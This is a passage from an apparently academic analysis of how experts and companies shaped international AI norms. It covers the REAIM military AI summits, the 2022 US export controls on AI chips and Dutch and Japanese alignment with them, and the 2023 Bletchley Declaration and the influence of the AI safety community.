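The government still removed language these analysts valued. In the February 2023 version, it asked states to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, echoing the American nuclear policy review of 2022. The November version omits that clause, along with "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase that had started the series.

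Endorsing states held one plenary meeting, where they formed working groups on assurance (checking that systems work as intended), accountability and oversight. Harjani (2026) writes in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* that the Trump administration paused this work in early 2025.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea initiated the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Dutch government wanted a discussion that covered more than autonomous weapons and included companies and researchers. Each summit has ended with a non-binding document that states may endorse.

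| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | Nearly 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The Dutch did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russian diplomats have called the process "destructive". At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The total reached 40 by the end of that month, and by July Spain's Foreign Ministry (2026) listed 45 in *A Coruña Declaration*. This is well short of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about 64 states, which the first two documents had nearly reached. Of the 45, 24 belong to NATO and already had their own principles, so signing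 committed them to little that was new.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two analysts at the Singaporean institute RSIS, blamed the fall in support on a delay of several months and on worsening relations between Washington and both China and Europe. The analysts rejected the idea that the UN had drawn states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea had also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI.

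Comparing the 2026 document with an earlier expert report helps show how much experts influenced it. The Dutch foreign ministry had set up a Global Commission on REAIM, with staff from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank. In September 2025 the commission published three guiding principles and five core recommendations. The 2026 document reflects all three principles but only two of the recommendations, on legal and ethical foundations and on national policies that keep humans responsible. States left out the other three, which called for a permanent forum, a network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over nuclear launches. The 2024 Blueprint had included a non-binding sentence on such control, but the 2026 document does not mention nuclear weapons.

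The REAIM document does include concerns raised by AI safety researchers. It lists loss of control among the risks of military AI and warns that advances, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence", may outpace methods of checking systems. It also encourages research on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Heads of government had discussed such risks publicly for several years before the passage on superintelligence appeared, so the passage is weak evidence that safety researchers persuaded defence ministries directly.

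The document is still close to the Pentagon's wording on weapons and decisions. It advises that software should "support, not replace" human judgement and that the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" to the circumstances, including the operator's training and fatigue. The United States declined to endorse the document, even though the text drew partly on American vocabulary.

### Companies as advisers and designers

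Military lawyers, officials and think-tank analysts wrote most of these texts, but they depended on companies for knowledge of the technology. Bode and Huelss argued in 2018 that armed forces make norms by using weapons. In a 2023 article on the European Union, they extended this argument to companies and described two ways in which companies gain authority over military AI.

Technology companies can shape the rules for military AI in two ways. Through the "front door", officials invite company leaders to advise them, which gives those leaders the status of experts. The EU's diplomatic service did this in 2018 when it formed the Global Tech Panel, whose members included Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Risto Siilasmaa, then chairman of Nokia. Through the "back door", companies decide how an AI system works, what its operator sees and how much its output can be explained, and governments that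 buy the system accept those choices in practice. A European rule on human control would then have to fit products that companies had already designed.

The evidence offered for the panel's influence through official channels is fairly thin. It includes tweets by panel members that the diplomatic service chose to publicise, which show whom officials presented as experts but not whether any of them changed a policy. The panel also competed with other advisers, such as the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had supported a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

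The argument about design is stronger, and officials have come to share it. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in October 2026 that companies' design decisions determine whether military systems are reliable and can operate lawfully, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warned that companies consulted on such rules could end up steering their regulators.

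Governments can also resist the limits that companies set on military AI. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argued in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that states need private experts' skills but also want to control how those experts use them, and that more of one tends to mean less of the other. They found that the United States had moved between building capacity with companies, issuing light guidelines, building its own capacity and setting strict rules. A dispute in 2026 fits their account. Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using its AI model Claude, after reports that American forces had used it in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon then reportedly asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over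 Autonomous Weapon Systems*. This would have removed the limits that Anthropic's usage policy had set on military AI.

### Choosing a favourable forum

European governments could have written common rules on military AI through the EU, which has a large body of AI law and many experts, but they mostly went elsewhere. The usual explanation is that the EU has little authority over defence. *The European Union's missing voice* (Javadi, Onderco and Vanhoonacker, 2025) considers this insufficient, because the same limits did not prevent the EU from strongly supporting Ukraine after 2022.

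They instead attributed it to forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever institution best suits its aims. They compared the EU, the UN, the Political Declaration and REAIM on how binding their results are and how open they are to people other than diplomats. Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands wanted different policies between 2019 and 2024, but all four preferred flexible groups of willing states. The EU was left out "by design".

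The choice of forum also affects which experts matter. The CCW deals with what the law of war permits, so the ICRC's lawyers have the strongest claim to speak there. REAIM deals with how to build and use systems responsibly, which gives engineers, company staff and think-tank analysts more to contribute. Some analysts both study the process and take part in it. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) assessed REAIM among 13 initiatives. Tim Sweijs was scientific adviser to the REAIM commission's secretariat, and Romansky, who also wrote *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was the commission's project coordinator.

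Major military powers also seek out the forums that suit them. Just Security pointed out that many of them want to keep talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW because of its consensus rule. Russia suggested moving the wider discussion of military AI to the UN Disarmament Commission, which also requires consensus. An American objection had already prevented that body from meeting formally in 2026.

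### Filling a gap or avoiding a treaty

Supporters of the responsible-use texts say the texts cover military uses of AI that a weapons treaty could not. The CCW's talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they leave out most software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to a human commander. The talks have also moved slowly, and will run for two more years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Vestner and Cleobury, in *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, thought that REAIM could bring together states that disagreed about regulation.

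The signatures support this view for many countries. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, four of the seven states behind November's proposal for a binding weapons protocol, had endorsed the REAIM text earlier in the year. Austria, which has led the push for a treaty at the UN, also helped lead the Declaration's working groups. These governments evidently thought they could endorse non-binding rules and still pursue binding ones.

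Critics see the texts as a way to look responsible without accepting limits. Sweijs and Romansky reported that the main criticism of the Declaration and REAIM's first text was that neither defined "responsible AI". They also described norm signalling, in which a state endorses a norm to improve its reputation without changing its behaviour. In March 2022 the United States and several allies outside the EU brought a list of voluntary principles and good practices to the Geneva talks, where it competed with proposals for new law.

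The American record only partly fits the critics' account. The 2012 directive preceded the Geneva talks, so it was not an attempt to defeat them. If Washington had needed soft rules to hold off a treaty, it would have had reason to keep them as support for a treaty grew. Instead it paused the Declaration, voted against the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI, stayed away from the talks that followed in June 2026 and declined to endorse the REAIM text. The consensus rule in Geneva was enough to prevent binding law. Biden's officials may still have found it easier to refuse a treaty with a declaration to offer, but they would probably have refused one anyway.

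REAIM will continue without the largest military powers' endorsement, and Kenya will host the next summit on 7 and 8 April 2027. The Pentagon's directive has more practical force than any of the international texts because American commanders must obey it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the think tank CSIS. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hasty revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. One problem with the existing rules, according to an article in Just Security, is that some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous because military doctrine and policy classify them that way. These weapons therefore do not need the senior officials'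 review.

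## The 2022 US controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips, and told companies to expect refusal. The norm behind the rule is that governments should withhold advanced AI hardware from strategic rivals. Companies that break the rule face penalties, which makes it much stronger than the principles of the OECD, UNESCO or NATO. The norm's supporters needed only the few states whose companies make the hardware to adopt it.

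### What the rule restricted

AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 carry out many simple calculations at once, and developers link thousands of them to train a large model. The 2022 rule applied to chips that met two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 exactly reached. The government had already sent Nvidia and its competitor AMD notices in late August restricting sales of such chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*.

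Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s, a similar adaptation of a newer chip. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection limit, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it.

The chip-making controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) focused on factories. Anyone sending American equipment, parts or software to a Chinese factory that they knew was making advanced chips needed a licence. For processors, "advanced" meant the 14 or 16 nanometre generation or newer. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such a factory, even to service a machine from another country. The bureau would normally refuse, but it would consider applications case by case for factories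 in China that belonged to American or allied companies.

The rule also applied to some goods made abroad. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the United States claims authority over a foreign product if it is made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is. This covers almost every advanced chip, including those made by TSMC in Taiwan. The United States had used this method against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. The 2022 rule extended it to advanced chips for any buyer in China, to Chinese supercomputers, and to 28 Chinese companies and institutes on an existing blacklist.

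### Matching controls in the Netherlands and Japan

American companies dominate several steps of chip production, but lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, come from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but Dutch or Japanese help could have cut that to a year or two.

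The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. Neither country's rules named China. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the two governments acted partly in response to American pressure and tried to limit Chinese retaliation. They adopted the American measure without its stated purpose, which is a form of what Acharya called localisation.

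The US, Dutch and Japanese rules still have gaps between them. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* urged the executive branch to use incentives and leverage to bring the Dutch and Japanese controls fully into line with the US ones. Bargaining has therefore done more than persuasion to spread this norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states matters little here, because three or four governments control most of the supply.

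### The commission and the Georgetown centre

Two American bodies had recommended controls on chip-making tools in early 2021. The first was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created through a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the defence and commerce secretaries chose its commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt, who also chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, led it. The NSCAI's *Final Report* lists executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the members. The commission took part in hundreds of discussions and gave officials advice, draft legislation and draft executive orders.

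The second was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It opened in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, which also funded much AI safety research. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research programme. He also sat on the commission, so the two bodies did not give independent advice.

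CSET supplied the causal argument for the controls. Its researchers argued in 2020 that modern AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that computing power is the easiest to restrict because so few companies can make the best chips. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned this into a policy proposal. China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies for its chip industry, but its most advanced production was three generations behind. Its factories still needed tools, materials and design software that only the United States and its allies sold. If democracies withheld those, China would have to keep importing advanced chips, and exporters could refuse to sell to buyers who would use them for weapons or surveillance.

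The 2022 rule followed only part of this advice.

| | Khan, January 2021 | NSCAI, March 2021 | US rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced factories | Presume denial | Presume denial, at 16 nanometres and below | Presume denial, with exceptions for allied owners |
| AI chips | Allow most commercial sales; stop dangerous uses | Limit uses that violate human rights | Presume denial for almost all buyers in China |
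| Allies | Act together where others could supply China | Agree a common policy with the Netherlands and Japan | Act alone, then seek agreement |

For chipmaking tools, the commission recommended a limit at the 16-nanometre generation, according to van Gerven in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. In December 2020, the Trump administration had set the limit for SMIC, China's largest chip-maker, at 10 nanometres. The 2022 controls moved the limit to roughly where the commission wanted it, within two years of its report. This may reflect the commission's influence, but most manufacturers changed the shape of their transistors at 16 and 14 nanometres, so officials had a technical reason to choose that limit.

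The government went well beyond both bodies on AI chips. Khan wanted China to stay dependent on imported chips because this would give the exporters leverage. Cutting off chips and tools together uses up much of that leverage at once. His paper did list limits on chip exports, chips made abroad with American tools, and access to cloud computing, but as ways to stop particular users or uses.

### From CSET to the White House

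Several CSET staff joined the Biden administration. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology in January 2021 and still held the post when the rule appeared. Matheny took a senior White House position on technology and national security in March 2021 and left to run the RAND Corporation three months before the rule. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, joined the White House science office, and Khan joined the council's technology staff.

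These moves, the grant and the two sets of recommendations are on the public record, but the claim that the four men put CSET's ideas into the rule is an inference. The White House has not published the drafts or named the people who chose the performance limits. In its background section, the bureau cited an assessment by the US intelligence agencies and its own earlier blacklistings, but neither the commission nor CSET. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) later cited CSET's supply-chain research, which shows that specialists respected the research but not that it had influenced the 2022 decision.

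The claim that the AI safety community shaped the controls through Open Philanthropy's money is a further inference. A funder can choose a subject and an institution without choosing the institution's conclusions, and CSET employed people with ordinary national security careers. The bureau justified the rule by citing China's nuclear and conventional weapons, military planning and surveillance of citizens, and did not mention loss of control over advanced AI. The grant let CSET study chips when few security analysts in Washington did, which probably mattered more than any instruction from the funder.

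### What officials already wanted

The simplest rival explanation is that American officials had decided to slow China before any of these experts advised them, and the experts supplied only the means. Much of the record supports it. In January 2017, before either the commission or CSET existed, a presidential science panel recommended defending the American lead in advanced chips against China, according to Fortune's *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* (2017). Congress passed a new export control law in 2018. In House testimony, Ball (2025) credited President Trump with identifying the problem of chip-making equipment in 2019, the year his officials pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML sending its most advanced machines to China. In 2020 the administration cut Huawei off from TSMC. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese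 dominance in semiconductors* noted that American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research already faced export controls when the commission reported.

Congress also created the commission to advise on a competition it already worried about, so Haas's warning about experts picked to justify a policy applies here.

That explanation fits the form of the 2022 rule less well. The science panel had put more faith in faster American innovation than in denial. Trump's measures mostly targeted particular companies, so companies not yet blacklisted could still buy. The 2022 rule covered a whole country and restricted the chips that matter for training large AI models. Writing such a rule required connecting a chip's technical specifications to the progress of AI, which CSET's researchers had been doing since 2020.

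The commission had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, rejected the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. So the administration listened to this circle of experts but adopted a more aggressive goal than they had recommended. The United States acted because of its rivalry with China, and the experts help to explain why it targeted computing power. Some of them had become officials by 2022, so any more precise division of credit would be guesswork.

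Like Adler's nuclear strategists, these analysts brought a theory into government, but the strategists' theory led to limits on both rivals, while the chip controls limit only one.

### Security language and the race with China

Political scientists use the term securitisation for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as an urgent threat. In the classic account, by Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, a speaker presents something as a threat to a group's survival, and if the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The theory leaves open whether the danger is real.

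In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts by officials, technical experts and journalists. They separated the language of threat, which names an adversary and calls for exceptional action, from the language of risk, which treats dangers as something to manage through regulation. They placed the national security commission's report in the first group and counted 696 references to China in it. Militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages in the report and 1.60% in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while regulation accounted for 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. A national security commission will write more about armies than a general order will. The counts show a difference in outlook but don't measure its effect on policy.

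The 2022 rule fits the theory in two ways. Officials cited an "urgent need" to counter China when they avoided a procedure that would have required public comment before the controls on chip-making tools took effect. They also removed the need to show a military purpose, arguing that exporters often cannot tell what a chip is for because China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry. In other ways the rule was normal regulation, with published limits, licences and a chance to comment afterwards. Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* reported that senior officials still hailed it as a paradigm shift in export policy.

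The commission described AI as a race that the United States had to win, and this framing affected other norms. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter had cited the prospect of an arms race as a reason for such a ban. American diplomats had resisted a ban before the commission existed, so its advice only reinforced their position. The commission also recommended that Washington affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China. Despite their countries' rivalry, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 on the need to keep that decision under human control.

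Elsewhere, the controls made co-operation harder. On 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip rules, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative that objected to technological monopolies and coercive measures by single states. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks on AI risks, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

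Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could discourage both caution and co-operation, even if no real race existed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells share this worry but argue that a measure against a rival can sometimes make everyone safer. For example, requiring AI companies to protect their models from Chinese spies also keeps those models from criminals and terrorists. Chip controls are harder to judge, because they may slow a competitor and leave more time for safety work, or they may convince both governments that they are competing to be first.

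### Loosened and tightened since 2025

The Biden administration expanded the controls until its last weeks. In December 2024 it added 140 companies to the blacklist and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, with rules that varied by group of countries. It would also have controlled some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

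Trump also reopened part of the Chinese market. After a summit with Xi in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip well above the 2022 limits. Since January 2026 the bureau has considered H200 applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and put a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States on the way to China. Beijing then restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

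Securitisation theorists would not expect a president to trade away protection against an existential threat. Trump treated the chips partly as an item in a trade negotiation, so the White House's commitment to the norm is weaker than the 2022 language suggested.

Other changes in November 2026 tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, which the rules on shipments did not prevent. Since 19 November a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. The same rule requires licences for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Control of cloud access was the eighth option Khan set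 out in 2021.

The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This was an unusual admission, because the bureau's own specialists normally draft export controls.

There is no longer much dispute in Congress over the principle of the controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December about smuggled Nvidia chips, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening remarks that national security had been "jeopardized". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of putting it at risk for profit, and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

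## The 2023 Bletchley summit and the AI safety community

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China accepted the text. AI safety researchers had been raising such risks for about two decades, but UNESCO's experts had cut a passage about catastrophe from their draft in 2020, and American officials had not mentioned people losing control of advanced AI when they explained their chip controls in 2022.

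### What safety researchers tried before 2023

Before the AI safety community existed, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. The first organisation devoted to the problem was what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of an AI more capable than people at any mental task. By 2005 its staff had realised that such an AI might wipe out humanity, and they began to work on preventing that. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, developed many of the same ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). MIRI and the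 Future of Humanity Institute both thought that aligning such an AI, meaning making it reliably pursue what people want, would be extremely difficult, and that AI progress might suddenly accelerate.

These were outsiders' arguments until the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. An open letter from the conference called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and included the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. Two years later the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, and published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One was that planning for "catastrophic or existential risks" should be in proportion to their expected impact,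 and another was that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled.

Little of this reached official texts. A White House report of October 2016 concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018 in a non-binding resolution. In its national AI strategy of September 2021, the British government promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but ministers set up no programme to act on it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

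Safety researchers had more success with companies. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. So when governments turned to the AI companies for advice in 2023, the executives they met had known the safety researchers' arguments for years.

### From a white paper to a summit

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory stopped. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its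 Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) judged that the letter had drawn headlines but had not slowed AI.

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March. It left existing regulators to apply five principles, at first without a legal duty to do so. In a box about a planned risk unit, the government gave existential risk from AGI and AI's effect on biosecurity as its two examples of "high impact but low probability" risks.

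In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging governments to slow the race to "God-like AI". On 24 April the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. At that point the taskforce's purpose was largely economic. It was meant to give Britain its own expertise in large AI models and to help businesses and public services adopt them.

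At the start of May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement asking governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". All three chief executives signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. Sunak responded that the government was looking at the issue very carefully.

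Sunak announced on a visit to Washington on 7 June that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The three companies promised to give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. On 18 June the government put Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce.

In September 2023, the UK government set out five objectives for the summit, four of them about frontier AI. The Taskforce, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, published its first progress report. By then its main work was testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

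On 26 October Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. He said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases, but that people should not lose sleep over it. He also said his government would not rush to regulate.

The Taskforce's change of purpose is the best evidence that experts influenced the government. Ministers created it mainly to help Britain build and use AI, but it became a safety-testing body under a man who had published an essay arguing that the technology was moving too fast. But ministers could have read the essay before they appointed him, so they were probably already moving toward a focus on safety.

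ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed people in many countries, so they cannot fully explain why Britain concentrated on extreme risks. Italy's data protection authority responded by temporarily blocking ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and the European Parliament added generative AI to a draft law about product safety and rights. The safety community was much stronger in Britain, where Oxford, Cambridge and London had hosted several of its institutes and DeepMind had its headquarters. British leaders also wanted a leading international role after leaving the EU, and no other government had taken the lead on this subject.

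### The declaration and its sources

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the full text but no drafts, so readers cannot trace the negotiators' changes line by line. Comparing the declaration with earlier safety writing shows which ideas governments were willing to endorse. Besides the letters and principles already described, that writing includes *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), in which Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and for any tendency to use them.

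| Subject | Earlier safety writing | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Extinction (statement, 2023) | "catastrophic" harm |
| What AI should follow | "human values" (Asilomar, 2017) | "human intent" |
| Dangerous abilities | Test for them (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) | Developers should test for them |
| Self-improving AI | Strict control (Asilomar, 2017) | Nothing |
| Speed of development | Pause for six months (letter, 2023) | Nothing |

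"Alignment" had been a specialist term, and its appearance in the Bletchley Declaration, which China and Saudi Arabia accepted, is a clear sign of the safety community's influence. Governments could agree on "human intent" without deciding whose values an AI should have. Paul Christiano, an American researcher who had written about "intent alignment" since 2018, joined the Taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, though by then many other people used the term.

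The declaration also contains most of the ethicists' vocabulary. One paragraph calls fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and human rights "critically important". But the agenda for future work covers only frontier AI. Governments would identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them and develop national policies, which could differ according to circumstances. They agreed to meet again in 2024 but took on no legal obligations. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the number of countries to 29, less than half of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about 64.

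The summit's more specific agreement had fewer supporters. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. China was not among them. Countries also welcomed a scientific report, led by Bengio, on frontier AI.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists stronger proposals to presume models dangerous until developers prove them safe, to involve governments early in training, and to require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The summary deferred all of these ideas to later summits.

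### People and money in the British government

Haas expected experts to have lasting influence when they take official posts, and Britain quickly gave them such posts. Hogarth reported that the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The Taskforce's advisory board included Bengio, the head of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), and Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. The Taskforce's early partners included ARC Evals, a testing group then part of Christiano's research centre, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Jade Leung, who had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and then worked at OpenAI, joined the Taskforce that autumn and became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025.

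Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI before the summit, is now a director of the AI Security Institute (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute has thus kept people and ideas from 2023 through the change of governing party in 2024.

Others moved from government to companies. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit and later advised the prime minister on AI, took a senior lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the AI minister in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that this "creates a clear conflict of interest".

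Open Philanthropy's money, which comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mattered mostly before 2023. It gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022 and also funded the Centre for the Governance of AI and Christiano's research centre. These grants paid for people and research that the government could use when it suddenly wanted them. The £100 million for the Taskforce came from taxpayers, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, relied mainly on other donors. The public record shows who funded and employed these experts, but not that Open Philanthropy proposed the summit or any of its wording.

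### Does the community meet Haas's test?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). In an interview on the Overthink podcast, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and looked at who worked on AI safety. The fund belonged to the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and collapsed with the exchange that November.

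The researchers then analysed four sites where the community forms and spreads its ideas, which Princeton CITP lists in its summary of the work:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice;
- forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do;
- AI safety research itself;
- prize competitions.

Career websites such as 80,000 Hours direct graduates towards jobs at AI companies and in government, and members of the AI safety community publish research on forums without peer review so that others can build on it at once. In a related project, the Princeton researchers asked people working on alignment about their work. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority) had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They also argued that its members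 are guaranteed a continuing voice because they work across companies, universities and policy organisations.

Ahmed and her colleagues defined an epistemic community more loosely than Haas did, by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Their evidence shows what connects the group's members, but they did not trace its ideas into official texts. They published in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors were critical of the industry. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the editors' view that a small cohort of industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish.

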